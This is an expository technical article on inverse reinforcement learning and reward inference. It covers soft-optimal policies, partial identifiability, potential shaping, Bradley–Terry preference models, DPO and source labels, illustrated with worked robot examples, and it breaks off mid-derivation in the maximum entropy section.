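# Inferring rewards from known policies: inverse reinforcement learning and preference labels taken from policy comparisons

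## Policies, rewards and preference labels

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned higher rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state or, for a language model, the probability of each reply to a prompt. Engineers normally choose a reward first and then train a policy on it. The reverse problem is to find a reward that explains the behaviour of one or two existing policies.

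One use for such a reward is to train another agent. Google Maps fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this improved route quality by 16 to 24%, and they know of no larger published application. The other use is to inspect a trained model. The objective that shaped a language model can't be read directly from the model, so *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward implicit in the model's decisions.

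Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a policy or from its behaviour. Another method, which needs fewer resources, takes behaviour from two policies, labels everything from one of them as preferred, and trains on those labels. Both methods use the terms of ordinary reinforcement learning.

### States, actions and returns

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it, the process has a set of states and a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each step from state $s$ through action $a$ to state $s'$. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. A trajectory is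 one sequence of states and actions, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The value of a policy in a state is the expected return from that state onwards. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. $Q^*$ is the action value when every later choice is the best one available.

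A robot with a low battery is in a hallway. Going left takes it to a weak charger and gives an immediate reward of 1. Going right takes it to an empty room, which gives no reward, and one step further is a strong charger that gives a reward of 2. There are no rewards after charging. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the leftward trajectory returns 1 and the rightward one returns $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. These are also the two action values in the hallway, so a robot that chooses between them with equal probability has a value of 1.4 there. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the rightward return drops to 0.8, which makes left the better choice even though the rewards are the same.

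### How a policy depends on its reward

To infer a reward from behaviour, an IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the policy depends on the reward. The simplest assumption is that the policy is optimal, meaning it takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. The optimal robot always goes right. When actions tie for the highest $Q^*$, an optimal policy may mix them in any proportion.

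People and trained agents make mistakes, so many algorithms assume a softmax policy instead, which takes every action sometimes and better actions more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)}.$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how noisy the choice is. The robot goes right 69% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\alpha = 0.2$. Policies of this kind are soft-optimal, and they come in two versions that use different $Q$ functions. A Boltzmann-rational policy uses $Q^*$, as if the agent erred now but would act perfectly from the next step on. A maximal causal entropy policy uses a "soft" $Q$, from an objective that adds a bonus to the reward at each step, equal to $\alpha$ times the entropy, or randomness, of the agent's choice.

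The Boltzmann-rational and entropy-seeking robots behave the same way in the hallway as described, because the only real choice comes first. They behave differently if there are two identical strong chargers beyond the empty room. $Q^*$ for going right is still 1.8, so the Boltzmann-rational robot still goes right 69% of the time. The soft $Q$ rises to about 2.4 because the robot can later randomise between the two chargers, so the entropy-seeking robot goes right 81% of the time. Skalse and Abate argue that entropy-seeking is worth taking seriously as a model of people, because someone with limited attention may avoid a plan that one mistake would ruin, such as a slightly faster train journey with several connections.

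Economists derived the same softmax formula from different assumptions. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, each person chooses optimally, but part of the payoff is a random shock that the observer cannot see. If the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the observer sees choices that look random and occur in exactly the softmax proportions. The formula alone therefore does not show whether an agent is making errors, likes variety, or knows something the observer does not.

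Language models call for a third assumption, because their tuning starts from a policy that already writes fluent text. This baseline policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is typically a model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training to imitate given replies. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

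$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It equals the average, over the tuned policy's replies, of the log-density ratio $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so it grows as the tuned policy drifts from the baseline. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward estimate is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

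The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, define $\pi^*$ by this formula and substitute it into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

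Suppose the baseline gives reply A with probability 0.8 and reply B with probability 0.2, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. The tuned policy then gives B 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 93% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$. If the baseline were uniform, the formula would reduce to the softmax policy with reward in place of action value, so a soft-optimal choice in a one-step problem is a special case of a KL-penalised choice.

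The formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, the log-density ratio is about 0.70 for B and −0.30 for A, and the gap between them equals the difference in reward. Anyone with access to both policies' probabilities can calculate this difference, provided the tuned policy is the optimum of that objective. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ remains unknown, but it is the same for every reply to a given prompt.

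### From preference pairs to a reward model

Tuning in this way requires a reward, and for most writing tasks nobody can write one down. The usual substitute is a set of preference pairs. Each pair holds two trajectories, or two replies to the same prompt, and a label that marks one as preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects such labels to scores. It sets the chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ to

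$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle.

A reward model is a network trained to supply the scores. With $y_w$ for the preferred reply and $y_l$ for the rejected one, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

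The loss falls when the model scores the preferred reply higher, and it is largest for confident mistakes. It depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, and practitioners fix the zero point by convention.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applies the Bradley–Terry model to short clips of behaviour, scoring each clip by the undiscounted sum of its predicted rewards. It also assumes that a human labeller answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when the answer is obvious. The plain Bradley–Terry model makes such mistakes vanishingly unlikely when one clip is far better than the other.

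For language models the reward model then feeds a round of reinforcement learning under the KL penalty. The whole pipeline goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the backwards formula for the reward and put it into the Bradley–Terry model. Because the two replies share a prompt, the unknown $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, and the loss contains only policies:

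$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, and $s_\theta$, which is $\beta$ times the log-density ratio of $\pi_\theta$ to the baseline, serves as the score. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the current policy ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

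The substitution loses no generality. Two rewards whose difference depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and under mild assumptions each family of such rewards includes one of the form $\beta \log \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

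The pairs of replies used for direct preference optimization (DPO) should come from the baseline model. Public preference datasets often come from an unreleased model, and for those Rafailov and colleagues built a substitute baseline by fine-tuning on only the preferred replies. Every score in the loss is relative to the baseline, so a poor substitute affects them all.

### Where the two methods come from

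Stuart Russell posed the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem in 1998 in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. LessWrong's entry on IRL lists among the motives that humans and animals have no visible reward function, and that learning a demonstrator's reward might help an apprentice learn the task. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave two algorithms for when the entire policy is known and a third for when only a finite set of trajectories has been observed. The paper also named the difficulty that has occupied the field since, that many rewards fit the same policy. By then, econometricians had been estimating preferences from sequences of choices for over a decade. Rust's 1987 work, a key reference in that field, extended earlier models of single choices to sequences.

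Learning from comparisons developed alongside IRL and partly from it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation* (da Silva, Costa and Lima, 2006) replaced the expert with an evaluator who cannot perform the task but can say which of two policies is better. Each answer puts a linear constraint on the reward weights. In a simulated rescue mission, the procedure converged after 3 to 28 questions, depending on the robot and the objective.

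Building on earlier work by Akrour, Wilson and others, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train deep neural networks. They chose comparisons because demonstrations are sometimes impossible. A person cannot easily show a non-human robot with many joints how to move, but can tell which of two attempts looks better. Contractors compared clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per comparison. Between 30 minutes and five hours of this work was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks tested. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no readily available reward function, from about an hour of feedback.

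A year later, some of the same researchers produced labels without a judge. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) paired clips from the agent's early play with random clips from human demonstrations and automatically marked the demonstration as preferred. These are source labels, meaning preference labels determined only by which policy produced each trajectory. Ibarz and colleagues noted that this method resembles generative adversarial imitation learning, a form of IRL in which a classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. This connection has had little effect on language-model work. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, calls IRL "conceptually close but oddly absent from RLHF practice".

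### What each method has to assume

IRL can start from a single policy, but it needs a behavioural model to infer which reward would have produced that policy. Most current algorithms assume that the policy is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising. For the robot that goes right 69% of the time, the inferred difference between the two action values depends on this assumption. The difference is 0.8 under a softmax model with $\alpha = 1$, but zero under strict optimality, because an optimal robot mixes two actions only when their values are equal.

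Source labels record which of two policies produced each sample. The method treats samples from the policy believed to be better as preferred, then trains a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss or a new policy with DPO. It doesn't require action values or knowledge of how either policy was produced. The labels cannot show whether the belief about which policy is better is correct, because they would be equally consistent if the wrong policy had been preferred. The best-fitting score is only a log-density ratio between the two policies.

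Even when the belief about which policy is better is correct, the labels based on it are wrong for many individual pairs. Suppose the favoured policy is the robot that goes right 69% of the time, and the other is the coin-tossing robot. In about 34% of pairs, the favoured robot goes right and the other goes left, so the label correctly ranks the rightward trajectory higher. In about 15%, the favoured robot goes left and the other goes right, so the label wrongly ranks the trajectory to the weak charger higher.

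## What a known policy determines about its reward

An observer who watches an agent for long enough can learn its policy exactly. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows this for soft-optimal agents. If every state is reachable from every other, the fraction of visits to a state on which the agent takes an action converges to the policy's probability for that action in that state. The observer can learn the transition probabilities in the same way, by counting where each action leads.

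Knowing the policy exactly removes sampling error but usually doesn't determine the reward. Several reward functions produce the same policy, and they can't be told apart by observing the same agent for longer in the same environment. This is called partial identifiability. How many rewards remain possible depends on the behavioural model, and strict optimality leaves more of them than soft optimality.

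### Optimal policies give inequalities

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises every reward under which a given policy is optimal. In the basic case the reward depends only on the state, so it is a vector $R$ with one entry per state. We label the actions so that the policy takes $a_1$ in every state, and write $P_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The policy's value satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$.

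The agent receives the current state's reward whichever action it takes, so only the next state matters to the choice. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to a higher expected next value, that is, when $P_{a_1} V \succeq P_a V$ in every state. Substituting for $V$ gives

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every } a \neq a_1.$$

Setting $R = 0$ makes the left side zero, so the all-zero reward satisfies the inequality for any transition matrices and any policy. Any other constant reward also satisfies it, because all policies earn the same return under a constant reward. Multiplying a reward that satisfies the inequality by any positive number gives another that does.

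The low-battery robot example shows how loosely an inequality constrains the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, going right is optimal whenever 0.9 times the strong charger's reward is at least the weak charger's reward. Writing the weak charger's reward first, the pairs (1, 2), (1, 200), (−5, 0) and (0, 0) all satisfy this condition.

One extra assumption excludes the all-zero reward in most cases. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider an optimal policy that takes every optimal action with some probability. A reward $R$ then fits if and only if some function $\Psi$ satisfies

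$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality for exactly the actions that the policy takes. Here $\Psi$ acts as the optimal value function. The all-zero reward would make every action optimal, so it now fits only a policy that takes every action. The robot's rewards of 1 and 2 and of 1 and 200 both survive. To choose among the survivors, an algorithm needs a further rule, such as preferring the reward under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

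### Soft-optimal policies leave one free number per state

A soft-optimal policy carries more information, because its probabilities show how much better one action is than another. Some convention must first fix the scale. Doubling both the reward and the temperature $\alpha$ leaves the policy unchanged, so van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, set the temperature to 1, as is standard. For an entropy-seeking agent, the softmax formula then becomes

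$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')},$$

where $V$ is the soft value of a state. The soft action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$. Substituting this and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big].$$

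The observer knows $\pi$ and the transition probabilities but not $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that $V$ can be anything. Pick an arbitrary function $v$ of the state and define

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s') \mid s,a\big].$$

We can check that this reward produces $\pi$ by taking $v$ as the soft value. The action value is then $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. Summing $e^{Q(s,a)}$ over actions gives $e^{v(s)}$, because the probabilities sum to one, so $v$ satisfies the equation for the soft value. That equation has only one solution when the discount factor is below 1, so $v$ is the soft value. The resulting policy is $e^{Q(s,a) - v(s)} = \pi(a \mid s)$. Every choice of $v$ therefore gives a reward that produces $\pi$, and the earlier derivation shows that no other rewards do.

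Counting unknowns and constraints gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The policy supplies $k-1$ independent probabilities in each state, or $n(k-1)$ in total, which leaves $n$ degrees of freedom.

The simplest member of the set has $v = 0$, and the reward is then $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. This reward fits the policy perfectly, but choosing it amounts to treating the behaviour as a habit. An agent with this reward has a soft value of zero in every state, so it gains nothing by planning ahead and would keep the same policy under any discount factor and any transition probabilities.

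The recipe works for any policy that gives every action nonzero probability, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent is soft-optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) concludes that when the behavioural model is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but need not be the agent's own.

### Potential shaping

Take two rewards from the solution set, and let $c$ be the difference between their $v$ functions. The rewards differ by

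$$r_2(s,a) - r_1(s,a) = c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(s') \mid s,a\big].$$

Changing a reward in this way is called potential shaping. It adds $c$ at the current state and subtracts the discounted $c$ at the next state. In the discounted sum of rewards along any trajectory, the amount subtracted at each step cancels the amount added at the next, leaving only $c(s_0)$. The total changes by the same amount for all trajectories from the same starting state, so the agent has no reason to choose differently.

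*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves from A to B, perhaps because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

The ambiguity matters once the environment changes. Suppose a robot at a junction goes left with probability 0.8. Left leads to one room and right to another, and the episode ends after one step in either room, with no further choices. The gap between the soft action values is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4 = 1.386$. At least two explanations fit:

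- The robot receives 1.386 for the act of turning left, perhaps because its right wheel sticks, and nothing for being in either room.
- The robot receives nothing for turning but 1.540 in the left room. That reward arrives one step later, and at a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth $0.9 \times 1.540 = 1.386$ at the junction.

The two rewards differ by potential shaping, with $c = 1.540$ in the left room and zero elsewhere. If the corridors are swapped, so that turning left leads to the right-hand room and vice versa, a robot with the first reward still turns left with probability 0.8, because it is rewarded for the turn itself. A robot with the second reward now turns left with probability 0.2, because its reward depends on the room it reaches.

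This result is consistent with the 1999 theorem by Ng and co-authors that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, because that theorem applies when the deduction depends on the state where the agent actually lands. With this shaping, the first reward gives 1.386 for turning left, subtracts 1.386 for any move from the junction into the left-hand room, and gives 1.540 inside that room. After the swap, turning left is still worth 1.386 and turning right is worth $-1.386 + 0.9 \times 1.540 = 0$, so the robot still turns left with probability 0.8.

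The simpler reward, which depends only on the room, matches this one on every move that was possible before the swap. The two differ on the moves that the swap made possible, and observations of the original environment provide no evidence about how those moves are rewarded.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the reward can depend on the next state, and the transition probabilities change for some states and actions. Then for any expected rewards we choose for those states and actions in the new environment, some reward function produces them and still fits the original policy. A reward learned in a simulator may therefore be wrong wherever the real dynamics differ, even slightly.

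### Observing a second environment

The swap also suggests a remedy, watching the robot again under different conditions. Let $x$ be the reward for turning left and $y$ the reward in the left-hand room, with zero for the right turn and the right-hand room. The first observation gives $x + 0.9y = 1.386$. Suppose a robot with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5 goes left 73% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.0. Then $x + 0.5y = 1.0$, and the two equations give $y \approx 0.97$ and $x \approx 0.52$, so the turn and the room both have positive reward. Swapping the corridors would also supply a second equation, because the gap would then be $x - 0.9y$.

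Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Take two soft-optimal agents with the same reward but different discount factors or different transition probabilities. Writing out the solution set for each and subtracting one from the other eliminates the reward. What remains is a linear system in the two unknown value functions, with one equation for every state and action. The reward is then determined up to an added constant, provided that the equation

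$$w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(s') \mid s,a\big] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}\big[\tilde w(s') \mid s,a\big]$$

can hold for all states and actions only if $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. The tildes mark the second agent's discount factor and transitions. In other words, apart from constants, no shaping may be invisible to both agents at once. The condition generally holds when the actions differ enough in where they lead. The leftover constant is unavoidable, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes a policy.

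A second environment also makes the behavioural model testable. Any single policy that gives every action positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward, but policies from two environments may have no such reward in common. In that case, the agents have different rewards or at least one isn't soft-optimal.

Two environments that are nearly alike help little in practice, because small measurement errors can cause large errors in the inferred reward. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in one of the robot's measured gaps would shift the inferred room reward by 1. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the stability of the answer depends on how well conditioned the linear system is. Rawat and Rust call experiments that vary the environment a luxury. They also cite work showing that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee successful transfer even if the reward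 remains partly unidentified.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. When an agent has a fixed number of steps left, its choice at the last step depends only on the immediate reward, its choice at the step before depends on the rewards from both remaining steps, and so on. If the reward function stays the same throughout, the agent's changing behaviour provides several constraints on it.

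*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies this case for entropy-seeking agents in deterministic environments. There the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the policy always determines the differences in total reward between trajectories from the same start. Recovering the reward of each step also requires trajectories varied enough that the step rewards can be worked out from the totals.

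When the environment is random, a known policy may not determine even the total reward of each trajectory. In a counterexample by Kim and colleagues, the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent can't influence which state it reaches, so its best policy is to choose actions uniformly at random, as it would be if every state had the same reward.

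### Assumptions that select one reward

An observer who knows only one policy can still arrive at a single reward by assuming something about the reward's form. Suppose rewards depend only on the state. In the junction example, the robot must then be going left to reach the room, where the extra reward is 1.540. The observer can sometimes detect that this assumption is false. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward consistent with the policy exists only if a certain linear system has a solution, and the system usually has more equations than unknowns, so it may have none.

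Shehab and colleagues consider rewards that may change over time, where the ambiguity arises again at every step. They propose two assumptions, one of which is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the final step, extends each interval for as long as a single constant reward can explain the policy, and starts a new interval when none can. They prove that it finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time.

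They also assume that the reward at every moment is a weighted sum of a few fixed but unknown features. Finding the fewest features means minimising the rank of a matrix, which is hard to do directly, so they solve a convex approximation.

In several grid worlds, the rewards recovered under these assumptions were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. Simplicity is a reason to choose one reward over another when both fit the policy, but the policy alone cannot show whether the true reward was simple.

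Economists more often fix part of the reward in advance. The traditional choice is an anchor action with a known reward in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which readers can always stop, and stopping pays zero. They also report a more general condition due to van der Laan and colleagues: it is enough to know some policy $\nu$ whose expected reward is zero in every state. This $\nu$ need not be the policy that the observer watched. Averaging the solution set over $\nu$ and setting the result to zero gives

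$$v(s) = -\sum_a \nu(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[v(s')\big].$$

This is the ordinary equation for the value of policy $\nu$ when the reward for each action is $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$. It has exactly one solution, which gives the $n$ missing numbers and therefore the reward. If the expected reward under $\nu$ is a known amount $g(s)$ instead of zero, $g(s)$ is added to the right-hand side. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests applying this to medical decisions, with standard care as the reference policy and $g(s)$ taken from records of past outcomes.

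Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption is "far from innocuous". At the junction, with "always turn right" as the reference policy, the zero-reward condition forces both room rewards to zero because each room has only one available action. The calculation then gives 1.386 for turning left. If the robot's true reward comes from being in the left-hand room, this answer is wrong, but it fits the observed policy perfectly and the error appears only after the corridors change.

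### Demonstrations and comparisons

Policies and comparisons between trajectories both provide information about rewards. Skalse and colleagues compare these sources by asking which rewards would generate identical data under each, given unlimited data and a correct model of how the data arise. Source A is no more ambiguous than source B if any two rewards that generate identical data under A also do so under B. The table gives their results for one fixed environment.

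| Source | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any trajectory fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| A soft-optimal policy, known in every state | Any shaping; how an action's expected reward divides among its possible next states |
| Trajectories from a soft-optimal policy | The same, plus rewards of unreachable transitions |
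| An optimal policy that takes all optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Trajectories from such an optimal policy | The same, plus almost anything in states it never visits |

Boltzmann-rational and entropy-seeking policies share a row in the table because the set of rewards that would produce a given policy has the same form under both models. An observer would still infer different rewards from the same action probabilities under the two models.

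Noisy comparisons of full trajectories are strictly more informative than demonstrations sampled from a soft-optimal policy. Comparisons can rank trajectories that start in different states, whereas a policy shows only choices made within a state. Comparisons also depend on the outcome that actually occurred. Suppose an action leads to one of ten equally likely states. A reward of 10 in one state and 0 in the rest has the same expected value as a reward of 1 in every state, so a soft-optimal agent behaves identically under both. A person comparing finished trajectories would rank the one that reached the first state above the others only under the first reward.

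Even so, comparing full trajectories wouldn't settle why the robot turns left, because both explanations give the left-hand trajectory a return of 1.386 and the right-hand one a return of zero. It would help to have the labeller compare shorter clips, one starting inside the left-hand room and the other inside the right-hand room. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that the labeller will prefer each clip half the time if the robot is rewarded for turning, but will prefer the left-hand clip 82% of the time if the robot is rewarded for being in the left-hand room.

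The noise in these comparisons is useful because the error rate shows how much better one trajectory is than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward grows. A labeller who never errs picks the better trajectory however small the difference, so the labels show only which trajectory is better. Soft-optimal policies are more informative than optimal ones for the same reason.

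Noise helps identify the reward only when the noise depends on the reward in a known way. The results for noisy comparisons all assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to returns, but source labels do not follow that model.

Combining two data sources can reduce ambiguity about the reward if each rules out rewards that the other allows. However, Skalse and colleagues found that most sources are ambiguous in similar ways within a single environment, so adding data from a second environment is more promising.

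### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that using $\log \pi$ as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. Shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount, the average of $c$ over the starting states, so it cancels when one value is subtracted from another. At the junction, always turning left is worth 1.386 more than always turning right under both explanations. Using $\log \pi$ gives the same difference, $-0.223 - (-1.609) = 1.386$.

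We can also predict the agent's policy after some changes to its situation without knowing its exact reward. If a platform removes an option from a menu, or a hospital restricts which treatments doctors may choose, all the rewards that fit the known policy give the same new soft-optimal policy, because the remaining actions still lead where they did before. If the change affects where actions lead, or how much the agent discounts the future, predicting the new policy generally requires knowing the reward itself.

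The reward can be even more ambiguous if it is only used to train a new agent in the original environment. Any reward with the right optimal actions is enough, and every source in the table provides one for the states that an optimal agent visits.

The notable exception is comparison without noise, which reveals the order of outcomes but not the distances between their rewards. For three outcomes, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 fit the same comparisons as rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5. Suppose an agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a fair coin toss between the worst and the best. The middle outcome is worth 1 in both cases, but the toss is worth an average of 1.5 under the first set of rewards and 0.75 under the second, so the agent should choose the toss under the first and the middle outcome under the second.

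Skalse and colleagues caution that a reward inferred from an optimal policy can rank other policies wrongly even if it identifies the best one correctly. This matters because training often stops short of the optimum.

If a language model's whole reply is treated as a single action that ends the episode, there is no next state, and the policy determines the reward up to one unknown number per prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$. Because that number is unknown, rewards can't be compared across prompts, for example to tell whether training rewarded a refusal of one request more than a helpful answer to another.

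If each word or word fragment counts as a separate action, the full ambiguity from reward shaping applies again. Shaping can move reward from one part of a reply to a later part without changing the policy, so many different reward models can fit the same language model equally well.

Inspecting a trained system therefore requires more information about its reward than copying or retraining it does. Someone inspecting a robot may want to know whether it values a room or merely tends to turn left, and one policy in one environment does not determine this.

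## How inverse reinforcement learning computes a reward

Many rewards fit a given policy, but an IRL algorithm returns only one, so every algorithm has a rule for choosing among them. This rule is often a side effect of how the optimisation works. Some algorithms require the environment's transition probabilities, some need to run new policies in the environment, and some work from a fixed set of demonstrations.

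### Margins and feature counts

Early algorithms describe each step with a short list of numbers called features, $\phi(s,a)$, which a designer picks in advance. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $R(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. A policy's expected return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

gives the policy's feature counts, the discounted amount of each feature that it collects.

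Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng built an algorithm on this idea in 2004. It keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every listed policy by the widest margin. Stop if that margin is close to zero.
2. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
3. Add that policy to the list.

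The expert robot at the junction turns left with probability 0.8, and each room has one feature. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert's feature counts are 0.72 for the left room and 0.18 for the right. If the list starts with a policy that always turns right, whose counts are 0 and 0.9, the widest margin comes from rewarding the left room and penalising the right room by the same amount. The best policy for those weights always turns left, with counts of 0.9 and 0, and is added to the list. No weights now give the expert a higher return than both listed policies, so the algorithm stops. Following the always-left policy on 80% of runs and the always-right policy on the other 20% reproduces the expert's counts exactly.

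The algorithm can copy an expert without identifying the true reward weights. If those weights have a length of at most 1, the returns of two policies can't differ by more than the distance between their feature counts, so matching the expert's counts guarantees a return close to the expert's. In the example, the final weights give both rooms the same value, which is necessary for a robot that mixes the two turns to be strictly optimal.

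*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) compares this method with Syed and Schapire's variant, in which the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The learner then minimises its worst shortfall on any single feature. Both methods can fail if the features leave out something that drives the expert's behaviour. In Ho and Ermon's tests, both mostly came close to expert performance on three classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but did worse than random actions on a simulated four-legged "ant".

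The original algorithm also takes a lot of computation, because step 2 solves a complete reinforcement learning problem for each new set of weights. Later methods have largely replaced it in robotics, although *Insights from the Inverse* applied a maximum margin method to language models tuned to be less toxic.

### Maximum entropy

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues replaced the margin with a probability model. Under maximum entropy IRL, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ grows exponentially with its total reward:

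$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot \phi(\xi)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\xi'} e^{\,w \cdot \phi(\xi')},$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ adds up the features along the trajectory. Of all the distributions that match the expert's feature counts, this one has the highest entropy, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the counts. The formula suits deterministic environments. Ziebart's later causal version covers random ones by letting each choice depend only on what has already happened.

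The algorithm picks the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. The log-probability of one demonstration is $w \cdot \phi(\xi) - \log Z(w)$, and the derivative of $\log Z(w)$ is the average of $\phi$ under the model. For the average demonstration, the gradient is therefore

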